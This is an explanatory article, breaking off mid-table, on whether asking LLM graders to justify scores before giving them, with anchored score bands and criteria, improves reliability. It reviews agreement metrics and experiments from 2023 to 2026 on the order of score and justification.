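# Asking a language model to justify its score first, within stated score ranges: does it make grading more reliable?

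## What the prompt asks for and what counts as reliable grading

Schools and testing companies now use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to grade essays and exam answers. AI developers use them to grade the output of other models. Both do so mostly because human grading is slow and expensive. Usually, a program sends the model instructions and a piece of text, and the model returns a score. Researchers call a model in this role an "LLM judge", an "autograder" or just a grader. Some graders see two texts and pick the better one. Others place a single text on a scale, which is harder in one respect because they have no other text to compare it with.

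People who write grading prompts often ask for a written justification before the score, state what each range of scores means, and list the qualities to judge as bullet points. Whether this makes grading more reliable depends on the effect of each request and on what "reliable" means.

### One prompt in four versions

Suppose a grader marks students' worked answers to a physics question. The shortest usable prompt is score-only:

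> Read the student's answer. Score it from 0 to 100. Write only the number.

This prompt sets a numerical range, 0 to 100, but gives no account of what a 65 means. A justify-first prompt keeps the range and asks for reasons before the number:

> Read the student's answer. Write a short justification for the score you will give. Then score the answer from 0 to 100.

With the two requests swapped, so that the number comes before the reasons, the prompt would be score-first. The next version stays justify-first and adds anchored score bands, which are spans of scores with a description of the work that earns them:

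> Read the student's answer. Write a short justification for the score you will give. Then score the answer from 0 to 100%, using these bands:
>
> 80 to 100%: correct method and result
> 60 to 79%: correct method, minor errors
> 40 to 59%: partly correct method, or serious errors
> 0 to 39%: wrong method, or no real attempt

The full prompt keeps all of that and adds criteria, the qualities that the grader should look for:

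> When you judge the answer, consider:
>
> - whether the student chose the right physical principle
> - whether each step follows from the one before
> - whether the units and the final value are correct

A rubric combines criteria with descriptions of each score range, though the term is not always used this way. *Create a prompt for a custom metric*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, calls the bulleted list of criteria the "evaluation rubric" and the described score levels the "scoring guidelines", and says customers can include either or both.

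The score bands show the grader how much an error should lower the score under the human standard, which the shorter prompts do not. The criteria specify what to assess but not how harshly to grade. Asking for a justification adds no information about the standard, so it can help only by changing how the model arrives at the score.

So a gain from the full prompt shows little about the effect of each part. If the score-only prompt produced scores 15 points too high on average and the full prompt produced scores 5 points too high, the bands could have removed all ten points while the justification did nothing, or the bands could have removed fifteen while the justification added five. Testing the versions in between narrows this down only somewhat, because every prompt with bands in the series also asks for a justification. Three parts that can each be present or absent make eight possible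 prompts, and the series covers four. Separating their effects requires an experiment that adds or removes each part independently.

*Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) compares two grading prompts on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations in which the grader decides whether a response meets a given criterion. The official HealthBench prompt asks for an explanation before the verdict, while the other, built on the benchmark's annotation guideline, asks for no explanation. The official prompt's verdicts matched those of physicians less well, with a macro F1 (an accuracy measure that weights both verdicts equally) 0.062 lower. But the prompts also differ in their instructions, and the comparison was exploratory, so we can't tell whether asking for an explanation caused the lower score.

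### Why the order can matter

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the prompt, the student's answer, and what the model has already written, but not on what it writes later.

In a justify-first response the reasons are already there when the model reaches the score, so they can affect it. In a score-first response the number is finished before the first reason appears. Write *x* for the prompt and the student's text, *r* for the reasons and *s* for the score. Then the probability of a whole response splits up differently in the two cases:

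$$\text{justify-first: } P(r, s \mid x) = P(r \mid x)\,P(s \mid x, r)$$

$$\text{score-first: } P(s, r \mid x) = P(s \mid x)\,P(r \mid x, s)$$

In the score-first line, the term for the score does not contain *r*, so anything the model writes afterwards explains a score it has already given.

This argument shows only that a score written after the reasons can depend on them. In practice, a model may list four serious faults and still write 85. Score-first prompts may also give different results from score-only prompts, because the instruction to justify the score is part of the prompt, *x*, and may shift the score even though reasons written afterward cannot. Asking for reasons first can also make scores less consistent, since two runs of the same prompt may produce different reasons and therefore different scores. And if a model reasons privately before its visible answer, its score may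 depend on that reasoning whichever order the prompt asks for.

### Amazon Bedrock's grader prompts

Amazon Bedrock is a cloud service through which companies run models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and others. It can also have one model grade another's answers. AWS's *Evaluate model performance using another LLM as a judge* lists Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 among the available graders. Amazon publishes the grading prompts in full, so they are a good example of the prompts used outside research papers.

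The logical coherence prompt in AWS's *Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4.0*, a page of prompts for the grader of that name, has nearly every element of the full physics prompt above. It gives criteria, such as whether the response contradicts itself or skips steps, and describes five levels, from "Not at all" (too many errors, contradictions or major gaps) to "Yes" (sound and consistent throughout). It asks the model for an explanation, followed by one of the five labels. Software then converts the label to a number, such as 0 for "Not at all", 3 for "Generally yes" and 4 for "Yes", so the model never writes a number itself. The later prompts in AWS's *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5* keep this design for logical coherence and put a "reasoning" field before the "answer" field in the output.

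The Bedrock prompts don't all have the same parts. The correctness prompt asks for reasons and then for "correct", "partially correct" or "incorrect", but doesn't define where partial correctness begins. Some criteria are actually scoring rules. One item in the coherence list tells the grader to answer "Yes" by default when a response needs no reasoning, so a batch of simple factual answers will score near the top regardless of the rest of the prompt.

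Amazon is not consistent about order either. AWS's *Define evaluation methods*, the documentation for a tool that improves prompts automatically, recommends describing each score level concretely and asking for a written justification before the numeric score. It also recommends including a worked example with a less than perfect score, to keep the grader from defaulting to high ratings. But the tool's default grading prompt, on the same page, asks for an analysis of the task, a set of weights, the scores, an overall score and the justification, in that order. According to the argument about tokens, a justification written after the scores cannot influence them. The page gives no test results for either order.

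The wording of the score bands should be examined as closely as whether the prompt includes them. Google Cloud's *Metric prompt templates for model-based evaluation* includes a sample five-point rubric for summaries that describes both a 4 and a 5 as following instructions and being grounded, concise and fluent. A grader can tell the two scores apart only by their labels, "Good" and "Very good".

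### Measuring a grader against people

Different numerical measures can give opposite answers about whether any of these prompts works. Suppose five texts have known human scores, and a grader gives each text the same score on every run.

| Text | Human score | Grader's score, every run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 70 | +30 |
| B | 50 | 75 | +25 |
| C | 60 | 80 | +20 |
| D | 70 | 85 | +15 |
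| E | 80 | 90 | +10 |
| Mean | 60 | 80 | +20 |

The last column leads to the plainest measure, the mean shift from human scores. With $h_i$ for the human score of text *i*, $g_i$ for the grader's score and *n* for the number of texts,

$$\text{mean shift} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (g_i - h_i).$$

A grader's severity is how far its scores lie, on average, above or below human scores for the same work. In this example it is +20. A positive shift is called score inflation, and a negative one harshness. Mean absolute error (MAE), $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i |g_i - h_i|$, is the average size of the misses, regardless of direction. It is also 20 here, but only because every miss is in the same direction. A grader that scored half the texts 20 points too high and half 20 points too low would have the same MAE but a mean shift of zero. To compare scales of different lengths, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading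 Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, divide the error by the range of the scale, which gives 0.20 here.

Pearson correlation, the most common measure of agreement with humans, gives a very different picture. It asks how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)(g_i - \bar g)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)^2 \sum_i (g_i - \bar g)^2}}$$

where a bar marks a mean. The grader's scores follow the rule "half the human score plus 50" exactly, so *r* = 1, the maximum. Any rising straight line would do as well. Rank correlation is even less demanding, since it looks only at order. Spearman's version is the Pearson formula applied to ranks instead of scores. Kendall's tau counts pairs of texts: the pairs that both sides put in the same order, minus the pairs they put in opposite orders, divided by all pairs (with adjustments for ties). All ten pairs agree,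 so both measures equal 1.

A perfect correlation is enough to identify the best text, but not to apply a pass mark. If 60 is a pass, the humans pass three of the five texts and the grader passes all of them. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, give a similar example in which the grader is too harsh. A worker rates five case summaries 5 to 9 on a nine-point scale where 7 is acceptable. The grader puts them in the same order but rates them 1 to 5, so it accepts none of the three summaries that the worker would use. Lyu and Thompson also found that the mean shift alone can mislead. One configuration of the model GPT-OSS-120B had a mean shift of only 0.12 points on that scale, yet its acceptance rate was 17.3 percentage points higher than the workers' because its scores clustered near the threshold.

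The grader's scores in the table also span too narrow a range, 20 points compared with 40 for the human scores. Subtracting 20 from every score would bring the mean shift to zero but still leave text A ten points too high and text E ten points too low, with an MAE of 6.

Ties are also a problem, and a prompt with only a few labels will produce many of them. Lyu and Thompson score how a grader orders each pair, giving half a point for a tie. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.507, about the same as random guessing. It ranked one item above the other in only 5.1% of pairs, and was right in 63.1% of those. A less careful study might have reported only the 63.1%, leaving out the ties.

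### Measures of absolute agreement

Several statistics penalise a wrong level as well as a wrong order. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) comes in many versions, and the one that Li and colleagues use to measure absolute agreement is ICC(A,1). For two raters it comes down to

$$\text{ICC}(A,1) = \frac{M_{\text{texts}} - M_{\text{rest}}}{M_{\text{texts}} + M_{\text{rest}} + \frac{2}{n}\left(M_{\text{raters}} - M_{\text{rest}}\right)}.$$

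The *M* terms are mean squares, which measure variation from different sources. $M_{\text{texts}}$ reflects how much the texts differ from each other, $M_{\text{raters}}$ how much the raters' average scores differ, and $M_{\text{rest}}$ the remaining variation. With the human scores and the grader's scores as two raters of five texts, these are 281.25, 1,000 and 31.25, which gives an ICC of 250/700, or about 0.36. The ICC is low mainly because the inflation makes $M_{\text{raters}}$ large. A "consistency" version of the ICC leaves out the term containing $M_{\text{raters}}$ and gives 0.80 for the same data.

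A study's label for its statistic may not match the version it used. *DV-World* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that make charts, calls its statistic ICC(A,1) and describes it as absolute agreement, but prints the formula without the rater term.

The ICC also depends on how much the texts differ in quality, because the same average error matters less when the texts are further apart. On a 0 to 5 scale, Li and colleagues found almost the same normalised error, about a tenth of the scale, on a set of news summaries (0.100) and a set of sentence pairs rated for similarity (0.102). But the ICC was 0.582 for the summaries and 0.905 for the sentence pairs.

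Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement in the data with the disagreement that chance would produce:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement between scores of the same text, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected between scores drawn at random from the whole pool. If disagreement is measured by squared differences, $D_o$ is 450 and $D_e$ is 500, so alpha is 0.10, barely better than random pairing. (Studies with a few ordered levels often use a distance based on order instead.) Alpha can be computed for any group of raters, so interpreting it requires knowing who they were. Alpha between two runs of the same grader would be 1 in this example. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, computes alpha separately for three graders and for three human annotators. Neither figure measures agreement between graders and humans, for which the benchmark uses other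 statistics.

For scores with a few fixed levels, many studies report the share of exact matches or the share within one level. Cohen's kappa corrects exact matches for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of matches and $p_e$ the share expected by chance. At a pass mark of 60, the humans and the grader agree on three verdicts out of five. But a grader that passes everything would get three out of five by chance as well, so kappa is 0, with a correlation of 1 on the underlying scores. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, reports kappa at the pass mark for this reason, next to correlations and MAE.

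Plain kappa counts all disagreements equally, whatever their size. Quadratic-weighted kappa (QWK), the standard measure in essay scoring, weights each disagreement by the square of its size, and is 0.31 in the example if every point on the scale counts as a level. The weighting can matter a lot. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a grader matched the human label exactly on 66.7% of items on a five-level scale and was within one level on 98.5%, with a QWK of 0.84. QWK between pairs of human experts on that scale ranged from 0.74 to 0.90. The grader's 0.84 would be hard to interpret without those human figures, since a grader can hardly be expected to agree with people much more closely than they agree with each other.

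### Consistency is a separate question

Consistency, which none of the measures so far captures, is whether a grader gives the same text the same score twice. Measuring it requires no human scores. A study can report how often repeated scores match, or how far they spread. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) uses a related measure for changes in the numerical range. It converts all scores to a 0 to 100 scale and calculates the share that differ by more than 10 or 20 points from the score the same grader gave on a five-point scale.

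Another approach compares the spread between runs with the spread between texts. In the form that *Metric Match* (2026) gives for averaged ratings, the reliability of a mean of *k* scores is

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_\alpha^2}{\sigma_\alpha^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2 / k}$$

where $\sigma_\alpha^2$ is the variance between texts and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ the error variance, which for repeated runs of one grader is the variance between runs. If these are 100 and 25, a single run has a reliability of 0.80 and an average of four runs has 0.94. The formula has no term for severity. Averaging more runs takes out the noise and leaves the 20 points of inflation exactly where they were. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, an audit of essay grading, puts it this way: "replication sharpens a biased estimate".

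Consistency also depends on settings outside the prompt. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token, and in Sunkavalli's tests it accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variation between runs, depending on the model. A study that sets it to zero may therefore find near-perfect consistency under any prompt, which is little evidence of the prompt's effect.

Anyone who tests a grading prompt has to report consistency, agreement and severity separately, and say whether they mean rank or absolute agreement. The grader in the table has perfect consistency and rank agreement, but its absolute agreement is poor and it scores 20 points too generously. These measures also diverge in real graders. Sunkavalli's twelve models had similar correlations with human scores but differed in severity by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale.

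A change of prompt can also improve one measure without changing another. Han and Kim had a model rewrite the parts of a rubric on which five graders disagreed most. On news summaries, agreement among the graders (alpha) rose by 0.069, a clear gain. Their agreement with human experts showed no detectable change (−0.007, confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021). On medical conversations and chat dialogues, neither measure showed an effect by the study's own criteria. Judged by alpha alone, the new rubric for summaries would have seemed to make grading more reliable.

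## Justification before or after the score: experiments from 2023, 2024 and 2026

If a score can depend only on what the model has already written, reasons should help when they come before the score and do nothing when they come after it. In a direct test of this in 2023, GPT-3.5's scores for news summaries moved closer to human ratings when it wrote its reasons first, but they moved nearly as much when it wrote them last. One later experiment found almost no difference in agreement between the two orders, and another, from 2026, found better agreement when the score came first.

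### G-Eval and its evaluation steps

The 2023 experiment used a method called G-Eval as its baseline. In *G-EVAL*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 grade news summaries and chat replies on one quality at a time. For coherence, the prompt described the task, defined coherence and gave a range of 1 to 5. Before grading started, Liu and colleagues added the line "Evaluation Steps:" and let the model continue. It wrote a short procedure: read the article and find the main points, check whether the summary covers them in a clear order, and assign a score. This procedure became part of the prompt for every summary.

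G-Eval is a score-only prompt with some extra instructions. It ends with a form marked "scores ONLY", and the model writes the steps before it has seen any summary, so they contain no comment on the text it will grade. Liu and colleagues call the steps "auto chain-of-thought", which makes them sound like a justification.

It also calculates scores in an unusual way. Liu and colleagues noticed that on some tasks the models gave most texts the same number, such as a 3 out of 5, and that they usually answered in whole numbers even when the prompt requested decimals. Both habits produce ties. So G-Eval weights each possible score $s_i$ by the probability $p(s_i)$ that the model gives it:

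$$\text{score} = \sum_i p(s_i)\, s_i$$

A summary that gets a 3 with probability 0.7 and a 4 with probability 0.3 gets a final score of 3.3. GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so Liu and colleagues ran each prompt 20 times at a temperature of 1 and estimated them from the results.

The steps themselves only slightly improved GPT-4's agreement with human ratings. The main test was SummEval, a set of 100 news articles with 16 machine-written summaries each. Crowd workers and experts had rated the summaries from 1 to 5. GPT-4's average rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.514 with the steps and 0.500 without them.

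### Four ways to ask GPT-3.5 for a score

In *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, Chiang and Lee (2023) kept the task description and criteria fixed and changed only the end of the prompt. One version was G-Eval's score-only form. The "free text" version dropped the "scores ONLY" instruction and ended with a question, such as how coherent the summary is on a scale of 1 to 5. In the score-first version, they asked the model for a rating and then a rationale on the next line. In the justify-first version, they asked for an analysis, as concise as possible, and then the rating. They ran each prompt 20 times per text at a temperature of 1 and averaged the scores.

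These are the Pearson correlations with human ratings on SummEval, plus the mean of the four. "Factual consistency" here refers to whether the summary sticks to the facts in the article, not to how consistent the grader is.

| Prompt | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-only with G-Eval's steps | 0.450 | 0.370 | 0.319 | 0.403 | 0.386 |
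| Score-only | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.361 | 0.353 | 0.347 |
| Free text | 0.460 | 0.476 | 0.477 | 0.324 | 0.434 |
| Score-first | 0.557 | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.509 | 0.498 |
| Justify-first | 0.635 | 0.537 | 0.479 | 0.444 | 0.524 |

Asking for reasons in either order beat the plain score-only prompt on all four qualities, with score-first ahead of it by about 0.15 on average. The order mattered much less. Justify-first beat score-first by 0.026 on average but trailed it on relevance, 0.444 to 0.509. Chiang and Lee did not find either order significantly better. They advised always asking for an explanation and suggested averaging scores from both kinds of prompt.

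G-Eval's steps raised GPT-3.5's correlation for three qualities and lowered it for fluency. Chiang and Lee find this unsurprising, because the steps often just paraphrase the criteria already in the prompt.

The small lead for justify-first also depended on the temperature. Chiang and Lee repeated the SummEval test at lower temperatures, with five runs per text. At 0.7 the means were almost equal, 0.473 for score-first and 0.472 for justify-first. At 0.3 score-first was ahead, 0.485 to 0.446, and it now led on factual consistency as well as relevance. One possible explanation is that at a temperature of 1 each justify-first run gives different reasons, so the average score draws on many of them, while at a low temperature the runs give much the same reasons, so the average keeps any mistakes in them. Chiang and Lee did not test this explanation, but results from newer models fit it fairly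 well.

Their results on a second dataset, Topical-Chat, don't show which order is better. The dataset contains 360 replies to 60 conversations, which people had rated for naturalness, coherence, engagingness and groundedness (whether the reply uses a given fact). Chiang and Lee calculated the Pearson correlations both across all the replies and within each conversation. Across all replies, justify-first leads score-first on all four qualities. Within conversations, score-first leads on naturalness (0.621 to 0.573) and groundedness (0.771 to 0.725), and justify-first leads on the other two. But the justify-first figures are identical to three decimal places under both methods, while the figures for every other GPT-3.5 prompt differ, so one of the two justify-first rows is almost certainly a copying mistake.

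The within-conversation figures also weaken the broader advice. Score-only did better than score-first on coherence (0.507 to 0.472) and engagingness (0.631 to 0.610), and neither row is the repeated one. The criteria may partly explain this. The Topical-Chat prompts describe what each score means, such as a 1 for a reply that is "generic and dull", while the SummEval prompts define the quality and give only a numerical range. A justification may help less when the standard is already clear, as a 2025 experiment with good and poor criteria also suggests.

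### Why score-first helped at all

On coherence, the score-first prompt raised the correlation from 0.344 to 0.557, and the justify-first prompt raised it to 0.635. The score-first prompt therefore achieved nearly three-quarters of the gain, even though its reasons came after the score and could not have influenced it. Chiang and Lee recognized this problem, noting that if a program stopped the model right after the number, a score-first response would look just like a score-only one.

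They suggest that a model told to explain its rating tends to pick one that is easy to explain, and that ratings close to the human ones are easier to explain. This is plausible, but their own free-text results make it hard to accept as the full explanation. Most free-text responses were a single number, although they had expected the model to do well by using its freedom to justify itself. The prompt hadn't asked for an explanation, so the model had no reason to pick a rating that was easy to explain. Yet the free-text ratings matched the human ones slightly better than the score-first ratings did on factual consistency (0.476 to 0.473) and fluency (0.477 to 0.451).

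The new ending was enough to produce the entire score-first gain for those two qualities and a little over half of it for coherence. Relevance fits Chiang and Lee's explanation best, because free text did worse there (0.324) than score-only (0.353), while score-first reached 0.509.

Even that evidence is confounded, because the prompts differ in more than whether they ask for an explanation. The free-text question for coherence repeats part of the criterion, asking how well the sentences fit together, and adds that 1 is the lowest score. The score-first prompt gives an answer form with labels for the rating and the rationale. Any of these details could change the probabilities of the scores. A better test would use the free-text question with and without a sentence telling the model to explain its score afterwards. Another would ask for unrelated text after the score, to see whether any effect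 comes from requesting an explanation or from requesting more text of any kind.

The practical lesson is about the choice of control. A justify-first prompt that beats a score-only prompt may owe its lead to the request for an explanation, whether or not the reasons do any work. Comparing it with a score-first prompt removes most of that problem, since both contain the request. Measured this way, writing the reasons first gained GPT-3.5 0.078 on coherence and cost it 0.065 on relevance. (Whether the reasons on the page actually drive the score that follows is another question again.)

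Chiang and Lee also found a case where justify-first made grading worse. Liu and colleagues' fluency prompt used a 1 to 3 scale, while the human raters had used a 1 to 5 scale and different criteria. With the justify-first ending, this mismatch significantly lowered GPT-3.5's correlation with the human ratings. Chiang and Lee think that writing an analysis made the model follow the prompt's mismatched criteria more closely.

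### Harsher scores for flawed dialogues

A small experiment the next year also found that the effect of the order depends on the grading rules. In *LLM as a Scorer*, Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024) had four GPT models grade dialogues written by another language model. The dialogues came in 25 sets of four to six, each with at least one problem, such as repetition or a contradiction between dialogues. On the grading scale, 1 means no issues and 10 means severe problems, so lower scores are better. The prompt also contained five special rules. One was to give more weight to the number of issues than to their impact. Another was to weight the worst aspects heavily instead of averaging over all of them.

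Chen and colleagues tried six output formats. They asked the model for a score alone, a score and then reasons, or reasons and then a score, and presented each of these in the prompt either as a filled-in example (with a score of 5) or as a description of the fields. Each model graded each set ten times per format. The table gives mean scores for five of the eight combinations of model and format style.

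| Model | How the prompt showed the format | Score-only | Score-first | Justify-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | Description | 4.03 | 4.66 | 5.78 |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | Example | 4.51 | 5.49 | 7.66 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | Description | 3.13 | 3.26 | 5.34 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | Description | 6.74 | 7.69 | 7.54 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | Example | 8.18 | 7.55 | 7.39 |

The June version of GPT-4 graded the dialogues about two points more harshly when the reasons came first. Its mean rose from 3.26 to 5.34 on a scale where higher scores are worse. Chen and colleagues report that its reasons were similar in both orders. So the model listed much the same faults either way, but they made its score harsher only when it wrote them before the score, as the argument about tokens predicts. Merely asking for an explanation barely changed this model's mean (3.13 to 3.26), though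 it changed the means of the two versions of GPT-3.5 by between 0.6 and 1 point.

The November version of GPT-4 did not follow this pattern. It graded harshly in every format, though slightly less so when the reasons came first. The style of the format affected its scores more than the order did. When asked for only a score, it gave a mean of 6.74 if the prompt described the fields and 8.18 if the prompt showed an example.

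To test the effect of the special rules, Chen and colleagues graded one of the dialogue sets 50 times in each format, with the rules and then without them. Without the rules, most scores fell and the differences between formats shrank. So the rules may have caused much of the harshness, with the justify-first prompts leading the models to apply them more fully. This would match what Chiang and Lee suspected about fluency, although a single set of dialogues is weak evidence.

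These results don't show that the harsher scores were more accurate. Chen and colleagues chose not to compare the scores with human ratings because they regarded the task as subjective. Every set contained known problems, so a 5.34 may well be nearer the truth than a 3.26. But the experiment included no sound dialogues, and a grader that finds fault with everything would have produced the same result. The order also had no consistent effect on the spread of the scores. Putting the reasons first lowered the standard deviation from 1.22 to 0.81 for the November GPT-3.5 but raised it from 1.15 to 1.42 for the June version.

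Chu, Chen and Nakayama published a follow-up a few months later, *A Better LLM Evaluator for Text Generation* (2024). They report the same effect of order, but the text overlaps substantially with their first paper, so it shouldn't count as a second confirmation. They also add a step that optimises the prompt, and conclude that this may improve the alignment of the scores if enough data is available.

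### Newer graders and single runs

Wen, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *HPSS*, compared all three kinds of prompt on two later models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, as part of an automatic search for good grading prompts. The search varies eight features of a prompt, which allow 12,960 combinations, and measures each prompt by the rank correlation between its grades and human ratings. They ran it on SummEval, Topical-Chat and three other datasets, which cover short stories and descriptions of hotels and restaurants.

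For each option, the search keeps a running estimate of how much it improves the correlation compared with the average option for the same feature. Wen and colleagues print these estimates in what must be hundredths, since one of them is −13. Converted to ordinary correlation points, they are tiny for the order of score and reasons:

| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Score-only | +0.005 | +0.003 |
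| Score-first | 0.000 | −0.003 |
| Justify-first | −0.006 | 0.000 |

The standard deviations across datasets and qualities are between 0.013 and 0.020, so the ranking of the three is barely informative. Other features had far larger effects. Making GPT-4o-mini write its own answer to the task along with the rating lowered the correlation by 0.130 relative to the average option. Generated evaluation steps like those in G-Eval lowered the correlation slightly for both models.

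One weakness of the estimates is that they don't come from a balanced set of matched prompts, because the search spends more time on promising options. But Wen and colleagues also ran a simpler test with GPT-4o-mini on Topical-Chat, changing one feature at a time, and adding an explanation made a negligible difference there too. They note that their results conflict with Chiang and Lee's.

The newer models may explain part of that conflict, but the number of runs probably matters too. Chiang and Lee averaged 20 runs at a temperature of 1, while Wen and colleagues used a single run in which the model always picks the most likely token. Wen and colleagues also tested Chiang and Lee's justify-first prompt, with some human-rated texts added as examples, using both one such run and the average of 20 varied runs. Averaging improved the correlation for both models on all five datasets, by between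 0.002 and 0.073.

*SEEval* (Wu, Hossain and colleagues, 2025), a study from Amazon, found similar results when it compared G-Eval's score-only prompt with Chiang and Lee's justify-first prompt, using Claude 3 Sonnet as the grader. On SummEval, with one run at a temperature of 0, the average rank correlations were almost the same, 0.487 for score-only and 0.496 for justify-first. With 20 runs, score-only was little changed at 0.484, but justify-first rose to 0.530. So most of justify-first's advantage on that dataset appeared only after averaging. On Topical-Chat, however, justify-first's Pearson correlation was already 0.064 higher with one run, and 0.074 higher with 20.

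Wu and colleagues then tested three more models, running each model once per text. The figures below are Pearson correlations for Topical-Chat and rank correlations for SummEval.

| Grader | Topical-Chat, score-only | Topical-Chat, justify-first | SummEval, score-only | SummEval, justify-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.575 | 0.639 | 0.487 | 0.496 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.683 | 0.659 | 0.536 | 0.537 |
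| Command R+ | 0.597 | 0.555 | 0.505 | 0.462 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 0.665 | 0.691 | 0.520 | 0.547 |

Asking for the justification first helped Mistral Large 2 on both datasets and hurt Command R+ on both, by about 0.04 each time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly worse on one dataset and the same on the other. A rule based on tests of only one of these graders could therefore fail on another. Wu and colleagues did not include a score-first prompt, so their results don't separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of asking for them.

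In their own method, SEEval, the model instead writes one explanation for each quality before grading, covering its interpretation of the grading task and how the task relates to its existing knowledge. This explanation then goes into the prompt for every text. For all four models, SEEval had the highest average correlation in the single-run tests. Explaining the task helped even Command R+ (0.636 on Topical-Chat and 0.521 on SummEval), although explaining the individual grades had not. It's a little surprising that SEEval works so much better than G-Eval's generated steps, which the model also writes before it sees any of the texts.

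### Better agreement with the score first

Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (June 2026) report the clearest result in favour of giving the score first, in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, a study of ways to make a language model write about a chosen concept, such as carrots, or avoid toxic language. They used OLMo2-32B to grade hundreds of thousands of short texts, scoring each 0, 1 or 2 on qualities such as fluency and whether the concept was present. They adapted their prompts from AxBench, an earlier benchmark in which the grader explains its score before giving it. When they moved the score to the front, agreement with human raters rose, and the tokens needed per judgement fell from about 150 to 10.

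The saving is possible because the prompt allows a brief explanation after the rating, but the program can ignore it and need not wait for it. This is the shortened score-first response that Chiang and Lee described in 2023, with the offer of an explanation still in the prompt. OLMo2-32B, like the other graders in these experiments, does not generate hidden reasoning before it answers, so no justification came before the score.

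A justification can be shorter than 150 tokens. The reason-then-score prompt in *BoRP* (2026), a method for grading dialogues, limits the rationale to one concise sentence. But even one sentence per text adds up over hundreds of thousands of texts, and Macocco and colleagues didn't need the reasons.

It is unclear how much agreement they gained, because they give figures only for the score-first version. Its linear-weighted kappas, in which the penalty grows in proportion to the size of the disagreement rather than to its square, were 0.856 for toxicity, 0.779 for the presence of the concept, 0.620 for fluency and 0.456 for following the instruction. The researchers were the human raters, and their agreement with each other averaged 0.82 on 30 shared texts. They used the same instructions as the model and didn't know which method had produced each text.

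A justification also had less chance to help because deciding whether a few sentences are about carrots takes less thought than deciding whether a physics solution contains an error. I expect the result to carry over better to other quick checks of short texts than to exam marking.

Changing the order of the score and justification is unlikely to fix what caused the low figure for following instructions. In 176 of the 326 cases where the model and the human raters differed by one point, the model gave a 2 and the raters gave a 1. Most of these texts elaborated on the instruction without really carrying it out. For example, the model counted a text that defined what a belief is as following the instruction "Explain a belief", but the human raters did not.

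## Justification with and without scoring criteria: a 2025 experiment

Chiang and Lee's results hinted that a justification helps less when the prompt describes each score, but their two datasets differ in too many other ways to show this. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested it more directly by grading the same texts with and without a justification, a rubric and a reference answer. Writing a justification first made almost no difference to GPT-4o's agreement with human graders when the prompt contained a rubric, and helped most when the prompt contained neither a rubric nor a reference answer.

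### Two benchmarks and one template

The human scores came from BIGGEN-Bench, which Kim, Suk and colleagues (2025) describe in *The BIGGEN BENCH* as a set of 765 test items covering nine abilities, such as planning, reasoning and using tools. Each item has its own reference answer and its own rubric that describes each score from 1 to 5. The rubrics are very specific. For example, one bases the score on whether the response predicts that Emma will persuade Max not to break a castle by citing Max's earlier experience. Human annotators scored 3,236 responses, and Yamauchi and colleagues used responses from three models: Mixtral-8x7B, Qwen1.5-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

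The second benchmark, EvalBiasBench, comes from *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024). It has 80 instructions, each with a good answer and a bad one that graders tend to like for the wrong reasons. For example, an instruction may ask for a summary but leave out the text. The good answer asks for the text, and the bad one summarises an imaginary text. Park and colleagues built the set for choosing between two answers, so it has no human scores from 1 to 5, and Yamauchi and colleagues could use it only to measure consistency. It also had no rubrics, so they had GPT-4o write some that were meant to lower the bad answers' scores.

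The full prompt contains the instruction, the response, a reference answer labelled as worth a 5, and the rubric. It asks for detailed feedback and then a whole number from 1 to 5. (Yamauchi and colleagues use "evaluation criteria" for the whole rubric, meaning the quality to judge plus the five score descriptions.)

For the score-only version, the researchers added a line at the end of the prompt that starts the feedback section and skips straight to the result. They appear to have left the rest of the prompt unchanged, so both versions include the request for feedback. Comparing them therefore isolates the effect of the written reasons better than a comparison with an ordinary score-only prompt would.

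For the condition without scoring criteria, Yamauchi and colleagues switched to a prompt based on MT-Bench, an older chat benchmark. This prompt still names general qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, but it doesn't describe the scores, and it asks for a short explanation instead of detailed feedback. Comparisons between justify-first and score-only within one template are unaffected, but differences between the templates can't be attributed to the rubric alone.

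The graders were GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, both from 2024. Each graded every response five times at a temperature of 1. Only GPT-4o also graded without a justification, so the experiment's evidence about the effect of justifications comes from one model.

### Agreement with human graders

These are GPT-4o's correlations with the human scores on BIGGEN-Bench, using the average of the five runs:

| The prompt contains | Score-only | Justify-first | Change |
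|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric and reference answer | 0.664 | 0.666 | +0.002 |
| Rubric only | 0.641 | 0.638 | −0.003 |
| Reference answer only | 0.570 | 0.591 | +0.021 |
| Neither | 0.422 | 0.487 | +0.065 |

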